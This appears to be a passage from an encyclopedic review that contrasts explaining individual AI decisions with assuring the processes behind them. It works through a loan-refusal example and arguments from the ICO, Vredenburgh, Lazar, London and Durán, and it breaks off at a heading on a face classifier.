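# Process-level assurance and action-level explanation of AI decisions

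## What it means to explain a decision and to assure a process

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look and which job-seeker needs extra help. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from thousands of past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. The rule can be so complex that even the system's developers cannot see why it treats two similar cases differently. Some researchers and regulators respond by asking for an explanation of the individual decision, while others ask for evidence that the system decides well enough for its job.

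Suppose a lender's model approves applicants only if they earn at least $50,000 a year and owe no more than $10,000. It refuses a woman who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000. Real credit models usually weigh more than two factors, but here everyone can see exactly what the model does.

An action-level explanation gives the reasons an AI system produced one particular decision or action. The applicant would learn from hers that her income was too low and her debts too high, and that either would have been enough for a refusal. She would also learn that a raise to $50,000 would not have got her the loan, because her debts would still have ruled her out. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change, which in her case was both figures. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. Faithfulness is easy to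 check for a rule this short. When nobody can read the model, a separate method usually has to construct the explanation after the decision. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it may describe the model wrongly.

Process-level assurance is evidence and argument that the way an organisation builds, tests and uses a system makes the system's decisions good enough for a stated purpose. The applicant is the decision subject (the person whom the decision concerns). She might learn from the assurance that the lender tested the model on past borrowers, that the model made mistakes at a known rate, and that she can ask a member of staff to review her case. This information does not include anything about her income. A regulator would want to know whether the training data resembled the people who now apply, and how often the model turns away people who would have repaid. That rate is hard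 to measure because people who are refused a loan have no chance to repay it. The lender wants to know whether it can lend on the model's approvals without losing money. The stated purpose matters to all of them because a model might be good enough to sort applications for a loan officer to read but not good enough to refuse people without human review.

The term "assurance" draws on a comparison with accounting, where auditors check a company's statements and records against the activities they describe. As Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues explain in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), assurance also examines the processes that produce the records, by gathering employees' views, observing how the organisation behaves and reviewing its quality controls. For AI, they want assurance to cover both how people designed, built and deployed a system and what that work produced, such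 as the data, the model and the test results. They do not try to show that a good process causes good results, but take it as a widely accepted premise. They treat evidence about process and evidence about results as complementary, with each incomplete on its own. This caution is sensible, because a lender could follow every procedure that good practice demands and still end up with a model that picks bad borrowers.

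### Explaining and justifying

The applicant now knows why the model rejected her application, but not whether it should have. If the lender discovered that people who owe $20,000 repay just as often as people who owe $5,000, her explanation would still be accurate, but the debt limit would no longer be justified.

The lender would be missing a justification, meaning reasons that make a decision, or the use of a system, acceptable, whether or not those reasons caused the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays a distinction in which an explanation shows how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification shows why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adopts a broader legal usage, in which a justification sets out why a decision is right and just, and the explanation is part of it.

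Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates the two more sharply. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and a chain of argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during deliberation. Górski wants the same kind of explanation from a bank that scores credit with AI, and thinks mathematical formulae and numerical weights are useless to the customer.

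Allowing justifications that don't reflect the causes of a decision is risky, though. The lender could refuse the applicant by its two-part rule, then go through her file, find an unpaid phone bill and cite that. An unpaid bill may be a respectable reason to refuse credit, but it played no part in this refusal, and if she pays every bill on time for a year the model will refuse her again. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that an organisation can offer seemingly rational grounds for a decision it could not otherwise justify, and so discourage the person from questioning it.

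### Why a global explanation is not assurance

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making models understandable. Its practitioners distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. Process-level assurance is different from a global explanation.

The lender's one-sentence rule is a complete global explanation of the model. But a regulator who has read it still does not know how many approved borrowers default, whether the limits shut out good borrowers from some groups more than others, or whether the bank's staff enter debts correctly. Conversely, a bank can learn a good deal about how far to rely on an unreadable model by counting the defaults among borrowers the model approved.

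*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that XAI methods describe how a model works but do not supply good reasons that would justify a result to the people it affects. A method may show that income carries a large weight in a model. Income has that weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training, so anyone who asks whether it *ought* to count for so much has to ask the people who made the choices during development.

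A medical example in the same paper shows how much a regulator can learn from a global description of a model. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A method that scores the importance of each input found that ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance in one network, while age and gender had more in the other. McDermid and colleagues think regulators should see this difference, which the accuracy figures did not reveal. But they warn against concluding that the network with the near-zero scores is less biased, because blinding a model to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it. The description therefore gives a regulator reason to investigate bias, but the regulator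 needs other evidence, such as a comparison of error rates between groups, to decide whether either network is biased.

The literature sometimes conflates explaining a decision with assuring a process. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a playbook on transparency, describes a scoring system at IEFP, Portugal's public employment service. Job counsellors saw the main factors that raised or lowered a candidate's score, and policy officials received a bias audit of the entire algorithm. The playbook presents both under the heading of an explanation's scope. But the audit is also a form of assurance, because it provides evidence about whether the algorithm treats people acceptably.

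A global explanation also does not establish what decided a single case. In Górski's example, income has half the weight in a model overall, but credit history may have decided a particular application.

### The UK Information Commissioner's distinction

The best-known official version of the divide is in British guidance, *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November, its code of practice on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming (Information Commission's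 Office, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

In the ICO's guidance, *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good governance and best practice throughout the design and use of its system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision. A Turing Institute guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), had already drawn much the same distinction, between "process transparency" and "outcome transparency". The ICO then lists six types of explanation (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact) and divides each into a process part and an outcome part, though it concedes that responsibility is, strictly speaking, entirely about process.

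In the refused applicant's case, the lender would address safety and performance at the process level by saying how it measures accuracy and why it chose those measures, how it kept its training data up to date and representative of the people it lends to, what outside validation it commissioned, how accurate the model was in testing, and how it watches for change over time. It would also describe its security controls and the stress tests it ran.

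At the outcome level, the ICO concedes that an organisation "may not be able to guarantee accuracy at an individual level", but says it should be able to offer assurance that the system operated reliably, securely and robustly when it made the decision. The lender might confirm that the approved version of the model was running that day and that no fault occurred while it processed her application. The ICO also wants test results and a clear statement of uncertainty, such as error bars, in terms she can follow.

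From this, the applicant learns that the system worked in her case and how it performed on other people, but not why she was refused. That reason belongs to the outcome part of the *rationale* explanation. So the ICO's "outcome-based explanation" is a wider category than an action-level explanation. Its "process-based explanation" is close to process-level assurance. The ICO's *Annexe 5* connects it to assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system has a property such as safety in a stated setting. The ICO uses "outcome" to mean the result in one person's case, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for everything a development process yields.

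The ICO uses "explanation" to cover both assuring a process and explaining a decision, because it considers the main aim to be justifying a result to the person it affects. In its view, an organisation must therefore show both that it acted responsibly and how the system reached the result.

### Who asks, and when

People other than the applicant also have questions about the lender's model. McDermid and colleagues list eight classes of stakeholder. Prediction-recipients, such as mortgage applicants and hospital patients, are affected by a system that someone else operates. End users, such as car drivers, operate a system and are affected by it. Expert users, such as clinicians, operate a system and may be held accountable for the outcome. The other classes are regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers.

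McDermid and colleagues also draw six purposes for explanation from their work with developers, industry and regulators. Clarity comes first because all the others depend on it. Compliance means checking a system against law, regulation or best practice. Confidence means judging how far to rely on a prediction before acting on it. Consent and control mean being able to accept a recommendation knowingly or to take over from the machine. Challenge means disputing a particular prediction. Continual improvement mainly concerns developers, but also investigators and regulators. McDermid and colleagues offer the scheme as a starting point that needs empirical study, and they expect one person to have several purposes at once.

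Timing separates the stakeholders as much as purpose does. The table condenses the scenarios that McDermid and colleagues work through.

| Who asks | Purpose | When | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | The data and the model as a whole |
| Service provider | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Before deployment | The data and the model as a whole |
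| Expert user | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | At the time of the decision | The model as a whole and the single prediction |
| End user | Challenge, consent and control | At the time of the decision | The single prediction |
| Prediction-recipient | Challenge | At the time of the decision | The recipient's own data and the single prediction |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Both the model and the single prediction |

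The regulator's row has no entry for single predictions, and the recipient's row has none for the model as a whole. In lending, the regulator would therefore get explanations of the bank's model, and an applicant would get an explanation of her own refusal. McDermid and colleagues add, however, that a lawyer acting for a recipient might also want global explanations, to see whether the model shows systematic bias, and that a challenge may call for a further explanation well after the decision.

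### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, group the purposes of explanation into three broader categories. They do not claim the list is complete, but it fits the loan case well.

In Huang and Grote's scheme, justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it might decide about. The epistemic part is whether the model is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases. The moral part includes fairness and legitimacy. They treat reliability as close to a precondition for the moral part, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair. The evidence for reliability is the model's track record, which ordinary people cannot be expected to assess. Experts therefore produce the evidence, the public receives assurance that it exists and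 meets proper standards, and the burden of proof lies with developers and the institutions that use the model. Huang and Grote acknowledge an opposing view, that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision.

Recourse is what a decision subject can do to get a better decision next time. For example, the applicant would need to earn $20,000 more and pay off $10,000 of debt. The advice has to involve things she can change, so telling her to be three years younger would be useless. It should also account for how her circumstances affect one another. A higher income would probably help her pay down the debt, which a counterfactual alone leaves out. The setting is cooperative, in that she assumes the decision was sound and the advice matches how the model works.

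Contestability concerns decisions already made. On Huang and Grote's definition, a decision subject has it when she receives enough information to ground a demand that the institution revoke the decision, though a demand for review or correction also counts. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the decision wrong or explain anything. A statement that the model was very uncertain about her case might be enough.

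Suppose the bank's file leaves out the applicant's second job and still lists a loan that she has repaid. With both errors corrected, she meets the two limits. Advice to earn more and borrow less would mislead her, because she already qualifies. She needs to see the figures that the bank used. The relationship has also become adversarial, because she suspects an error that the bank may prefer nobody finds, and she has to find it herself.

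Huang and Grote deliberately keep contestability narrow to separate what one person needs for her own case from what an institution needs to defend its model. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, bring the two closer together by arguing that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. If every figure in the applicant's file were correct and the fault lay in the $50,000 limit itself, she would not find the fault by reading the file. She would need the bank's reasons for setting the limit there.

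## The case for explaining each decision

The refused applicant would find the bank's reasons useful, but that alone does not oblige the bank to give them. Explaining takes work, and a bank may have commercial grounds for secrecy. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that powerful institutions still owe people explanations.

Her leading example is IMPACT, a model that scored teachers' performance and helped Washington, D.C., decide whom to fire. The city introduced it as part of an effort, begun in 2009, to improve a school system in which only eight percent of eighth graders were working at grade level in mathematics. The model was complex, and its developer, Mathematica Policy Research, treated it as proprietary. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how anyone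 could justify using a measure they could not explain to judge people.

A teacher fired without an explanation of her score cannot tell whether it reflects bad teaching, a difficult class or a typing error. She also does not know whether an appeal is worth the trouble or what to do differently at her next school.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To establish one, she has to show that people share a weighty interest, that something threatens it, that the right protects it better than the alternatives, and that the burden the right imposes is tolerable. She considers a burden tolerable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

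Vredenburgh calls the interest informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. A teacher would exercise it by commenting on a scoring rule before the city adopts it, working out how to raise her score, and getting a wrong score corrected. Vredenburgh calls these abilities representation, agency and accountability. Agency depends on accountability, because few people would spend years earning a qualification if an uncorrected mistake could undo that work.

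The interest matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, which for Vredenburgh include private institutions that control goods such as jobs and credit. The people at the top of a hierarchy set the rules and have discretion in applying them, yet they often know little about those affected. In criminal law, for example, most people accept that a state may punish someone only if that person had the chance to obey the law. Similarly, a competition for a post is unfair if some candidates know the criteria and others have to guess, even when the winner is well qualified. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues on grounds of autonomy that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can stop people from shaping their lives around their own goals. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base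 the right on trust.

The threat to this interest is older than computers. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh points out that the power and complexity of institutions make self-advocacy important but also make institutions opaque. Algorithms add to this opacity. For example, a work platform can automatically remove a worker whose continuously updated rating falls below some level, and trade secrecy law may protect the formula.

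Auditors could instead look for unfairness and publish their evidence, which would burden decision-makers less than explaining each decision. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it. Similarly, a woman who learns that she was refused a job because of her credit score cannot easily object unless she also learns that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness. She can then argue that it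 is a poor sign.

### What the right covers and what it costs

Vredenburgh's right to explanation has two parts. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it in the case at hand. A causal explanation describes what people would generally have to do to satisfy the rule, for example which financial habits help borrowers repay. She does not ask for the causal history of a particular decision.

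For the loan applicant, this would often be enough. If the bank publishes its two limits and its reasons for them, she can compare the limits with her own income and debts and see why it refused her. Vredenburgh gives a similar, real example. An Australian government algorithm looked for overpaid welfare recipients and assumed each person's yearly income arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. People with seasonal or irregular work therefore got mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

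But those recipients knew what they had earned and when, and the faulty rule was simple arithmetic. To check her IMPACT score in this way, a teacher would have needed to see the model's data about her and get help with the calculation. The more complex the rule, the less a general statement of it reveals about one decision. Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports action-level explanation most strongly where people cannot work out their own result from the published rule.

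A detailed explanation may be too hard for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what matters. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would solve this, but institutions could reasonably refuse such a heavy burden. Vredenburgh instead proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules. A bank could keep its complex model and explain decisions with a simpler one, after checking the simpler model's outputs against the original's. She also notes that US credit law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons for adverse decisions, which suggests that the burden is manageable.

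The philosophers Grote and Paulo object that laypeople lack the statistical and domain knowledge to use explanations of algorithmic decisions. *Information That Matters* (2024) gives this objection some support, noting that what people need from an explanation can depend on how much they know about AI and the field in question. Vredenburgh replies that institutions should also provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility decisions in a pilot program, claimants received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before the change, they could have phoned a caseworker and learned which document or signature was missing. A claimant who is told that a signature is missing can supply it without knowing any statistics. An advocate who sees many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant could, such as employers repeatedly rejecting people with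 Behm's diagnosis.

This is a good answer to the complaint about laypeople, though it makes them depend on their advisers. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that technical disclosures give power to AI experts from private companies, who can evaluate a model or obscure its details without answering to the public. A free adviser would have to be independent of the bank and the model's developer. Vredenburgh thinks such advisers are affordable because most of what they need to know concerns the institution rather than the individual case, but she does not estimate the cost.

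She also holds that the duty varies with the stakes. It doesn't apply to trivial decisions, and institutions that hand out benefits may give more abstract explanations than those that impose harms or control entitlements. When a high-stakes decision concerns a harm or an entitlement, institutions violate the right if they use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases.

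### What the governed are owed

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases a duty to explain on the relation between those who govern and everyone they govern. He argues that good results are not enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, and the public must be able to check both. He calls this last condition the publicity requirement.

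Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this one cannot prove her appointment. Lazar concludes that she has no authority over you, even though the system did select her. On this view, authority partly consists in people being able to know about it, so an explanation does more than help them discover whether an authority is genuine.

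Several of Lazar's requirements apply to individual decisions. A person facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons behind it and defend herself. She should also be able to find out whether the result was robust. If a tiny change in her data would have reversed it, or if the engineers chose arbitrarily between two equally accurate models that gave different results for her, she has grounds for complaint that would not show up in the model's overall accuracy.

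Lazar accepts the objection that people prefer accuracy to explanation in medicine, but doubts that it carries over to a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he would be rearrested. Most patients would choose a mysterious treatment over one that doctors understand if the mysterious one worked better. Trials can measure how well a treatment works, and patients usually share their doctors' aims and have good reason to trust them. In the jail case, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, and he has little reason to assume that the authorities share his interests.

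Lazar does not, however, ask for every decision to come with an explanation. He argues that those in power owe a duty to explain mainly to the political community, and can sometimes meet it by explaining the decision system as a whole. But they must always be able to explain a decision when the public calls for it. The duty is strongest for bodies that use power to govern, such as a welfare agency or a dominant online platform. On this argument, one small lender among hundreds has a weaker duty. Vredenburgh similarly thinks personalised explanations of credit decisions matter less if banks use many different scoring models.

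Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of whether people believe that power over them is rightful. He cites research finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give understandable reasons. Where an institution cannot explain every output, he recommends published principles for the system, short letters of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a way to have a decision reviewed. The research on acceptance gives institutions a practical reason to explain their decisions, but it cannot show that the explanations are true, since a plausible false one might also make people more accepting.

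Pamuk objects to relying on counterfactual explanations because they leave out the reasons for a decision. She imagines a child-protection agency whose algorithm tells parents that they could get their child back by moving house or entering mental health treatment. The parents learn how to reach their goal, but they have little choice except to follow instructions they cannot question. Pamuk concludes that governments should justify the system to the public, according to standards that citizens have set politically. Her example also gives the parents a reason to want more than a counterfactual about their own case, because they could dispute the agency's judgment if they knew why it thought their home was dangerous.

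### The reasons behind the decision

The bank might try to avoid all this by showing that its refusal was correct, without saying what led to it. Some philosophers think this would serve applicants better. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for procedural fairness and contestability than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. *Justifiability and AI* defends a similar goal and draws on a distinction between motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not anyone acted on them.

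Dishaw, by contrast, holds that justifying a decision to someone must include giving them the reasons for it. The lender found the applicant's unpaid phone bill only after refusing her, so citing the bill would not meet this requirement. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithmic decision is acceptable only if its recipient considers it justified. The lender's explanation might pass that test until the applicant learned that the lender had found the bill after refusing her.

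Lazar adds that a bare justification addresses only whether a decision was permissible, not how it was made or who had the authority to make it. People may need explanations most when a decision was wrong, and then there is no good justification to offer. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, give a different account, in which the wrong is a failure to give people the consideration that decision-makers owe them. Reasons assembled after a decision cannot show that anyone considered the applicant's case before making it.

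The actual reasons still have to be good ones, so the bank must both cite what drove the refusal and defend it.

### Acting on a single output

People who use AI systems also need explanations. When a system predicts that a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, the doctor has to decide whether to believe that prediction. If the system is right 86% of the time, about one in seven of its predictions is wrong, and she cannot tell from that figure which ones. An explanation might help her identify them. If it shows that the prediction rests on an oxygen reading, and she knows that the sensor has slipped, she can disregard the prediction.

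In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that even someone who cares only about results should worry about opaque advice, because people use it badly. He cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who gave an answer and could then revise it after seeing the output of an AI that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed.

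People can also rely on a system too much. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one.

These results undermine the assumption that a more accurate system produces better decisions. They do not show that explanations would have helped, because the comparisons were with no AI and with a less accurate AI. Buijsman himself thinks current explanations usually fall short of what people need to rely on a system appropriately. He proposes avoiding opaque AI in roles where people merely check its outputs, and arranging the work so that a human can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. For instance, the doctor could assess the patient's breathing herself and record that assessment as her reason. The patient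 would then get an explanation even though nobody could explain the model.

### Whether there is anything to explain

Such arguments are much weaker if no one can produce the explanations they call for. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can do so reliably. She holds that an explanation must at least identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have been different, and it may be impossible to find one reliably in a complex model.

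Even a correct difference-maker may not be informative enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Such a history may be good evidence that someone handles credit responsibly, or it may merely be a sign of wealth, which would be a less fair basis for lending. To tell which, the applicant needs to know why loan history counted. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained. She adds that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

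The mortgage applicant can put her question to the bank, though, and the bank does have reasons. Taylor objects that companies often keep their reasons secret. But a right to explanation is meant to override that secrecy, and Vredenburgh thinks it gives lawmakers reason to reconsider the protection of trade secrets. The case is harder when no human chose the factor behind the decision. If the model picked out loan history during training, the bank may be able to say only that loan history predicted repayment in past data. That is a weak reason, but the applicant can at least challenge it. Assessing outcomes does not fully replace an explanation either. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy, and an applicant who learns that the bank's lending is fair overall still does not know what to do about her own refusal.

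Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation can let people judge a decision without describing the inner workings of the system that made it. We already treat human decisions this way. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the members, such as a belief that towers would spoil the local parks. They do not ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from machines, since they now occupy roles that humans used to fill and a neural network is no more inscrutable than a brain.

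He says the explanation must be brief enough for a person to grasp and must predict, considerably better than chance, what the system would do with other inputs. His best example is a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the widely used explanation method LIME, showed in 2016 that the model relied on snow in the background. A person can see, without knowing the model's internal calculations, that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. The same holds for a tool that gives a prisoner a high risk score because of his ethnic background.

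Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. As his title suggests, the difference is that people who give a reason for a decision come under pressure to follow it in later ones. A loan officer who cites an applicant's debts, for example, is under pressure to treat the next applicant's debts the same way. An explanation generated by separate software puts no such pressure on a model. Zerilli's second condition partly meets this point, because people can use an explanation that predicts the model's other decisions to see how it will treat the next applicant. But that explanation may stop being true if developers retrain the model.

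An explanation that predicts a model's outputs may also be unfaithful to how the model produced them. Zerilli discusses a risk model that uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he thinks this would make it valuable, although he admits that it would mislead. It might give a researcher a useful lead when looking for discrimination. But a prisoner who used it to challenge his score would learn that race was never an input, and he would still not know that his age had counted against him. Someone who wants to contest a decision therefore needs a faithful explanation, which Zerilli's conditions do not guarantee, and testing is needed to find out whether current methods can provide one.

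Zerilli accepts that some decisions call for deeper explanations, for example when a system malfunctions. He also describes cases in which people know why a system made a decision but cannot tell whether the reason is a good one. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, which doctors could explain because such patients tend to receive more aggressive treatment. Other correlations have no known explanation, and Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss them just because they seem strange. If a bank's model refused someone a loan because of such a correlation, even a perfectly accurate explanation would not let her tell whether the bank had treated her fairly.

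## The case for assuring the process instead

Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people have trusted it for decades. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, use the drug to show that trust does not require understanding. People trust medicines because of clinical trials and because a regulator they consider competent has approved them. If the public believed that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patient safety, its approval would give them little reason to trust a drug. Supporters of process-level assurance think an AI system can earn trust in much the same way.

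### The argument from medicine

Babic and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alex John London, who in 2019 compared opaque AI with medicine. London accepts that experts in some fields ought to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because engineers have detailed models of loads and materials. Medicine has few theories that good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and for half a century they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps.

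Confident medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting more cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than the comparison group. About half the drugs that reach the final stage of testing fail there, though their developers could presumably explain why they should work.

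London concludes that where theory is weak, test results are better evidence than explanations. If a hospital chose a less accurate diagnostic model because doctors could follow its reasoning, it would miss more disease. Some writers therefore call the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one they can't interpret, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This is a fair practical point, since doctors have to use an accurate model for patients to benefit from it.

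London would approve a model only for the specific task on which people have tested it. He draws this lesson from a pneumonia system that rated patients with asthma as likely to recover, although the case seems to count against his view, because doctors caught the problem by seeing what the system had learned. The system is right about who is likely to die under a hospital's usual care, which is aggressive for patients with asthma, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can safely go home. London also wants trials that compare how patients fare when doctors use the model with how they fare under ordinary care.

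Those trials are essential to the comparison with drugs. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, so it shows what the drug does to patients. An accuracy test only compares a model's outputs with known answers. It doesn't show what happens when people act on those outputs, and the recruiters who did worse with a more accurate system show that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better decisions. Paracetamol is therefore a good precedent for using an unexplained model only if someone has tested the model in use. Such a test would be harder for a bank than for a hospital, because the bank would have to lend to some of the applicants its model rejected and accept the losses.

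### Computational reliabilism

In the chapter *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Juan Durán tries to show that people are right to rely on methods they cannot explain. He builds on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with two bird-watchers. A novice and an expert see the same bird, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. But the expert may be unable to say how she recognised the bird, beyond pointing out that she knows about birds.

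Durán calls his version computational reliabilism. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means roughly good enough for the purpose. Its developers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", Durán's term for methods, practices and kinds of expertise that give people reason to rely on it. Nobody has to trace how the algorithm got from a particular input to its output.

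Durán disagrees with Goldman about what makes a process reliable. He reads Goldman as counting how often a process gets things right. Durán's own test is how often it would do so over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A lender's model with an excellent record from a period of low unemployment could still fail this test because it would go wrong in a recession.

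Another difference matters more for assurance. In Goldman's theory, the expert's belief about the bird is justified whether or not anyone knows that she is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism, since Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018, has also required people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. A bank defending its model would therefore need evidence that the model is reliable, even if the model does work. Process-level assurance provides that evidence.

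Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an argument against relying on explanations. They imagine an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that shows which facts about the patient led to each dose. The second program might ignore facts that mattered or group patients in a misleading way. Its neat charts will make doctors feel they understand the dosing system, but the doctors need a reason to think the charts are right. A third program that explained the second would only postpone the problem. Sooner or later the doctors have to rely on evidence that a program works, and they could have asked for that evidence about the dosing system in the first place.

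This is a strong argument against relying on untested post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, such as the lender's two limits. Durán and Jongsma also say that transparency can contribute to a system's reliability, so they are not asking hospitals to stop looking inside their models.

### Three kinds of evidence for reliability

Durán sorts his indicators into three types:

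- **Technical performance** includes an algorithm's accuracy and error rates, the way its developers collected and handled data, and how well it copes with unfamiliar cases.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm makes use of established concepts and theories, and whether the people who built it had the right expertise.
- **The social construction of reliability** is the work that a wider community does when it debates an algorithm's outputs, tests them and tries to replicate them.

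His main example of all three is a system from the company BenevolentAI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might help patients, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system used a search method with a good track record. It also drew on a large map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which gave its suggestion some grounding in biology. But other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. Neither the software nor the biology had revealed this problem. The original researchers largely agreed with the warning.

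A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. A bank that buys a credit model from another country should expect similar problems.

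Durán admits that he does not say how to weigh the indicators against one another, which is the theory's weak point. So two people could agree on every fact about a bank's model and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough for anyone to believe its outputs. But the theory does explain why one impressive indicator is not enough.

### The face classifier

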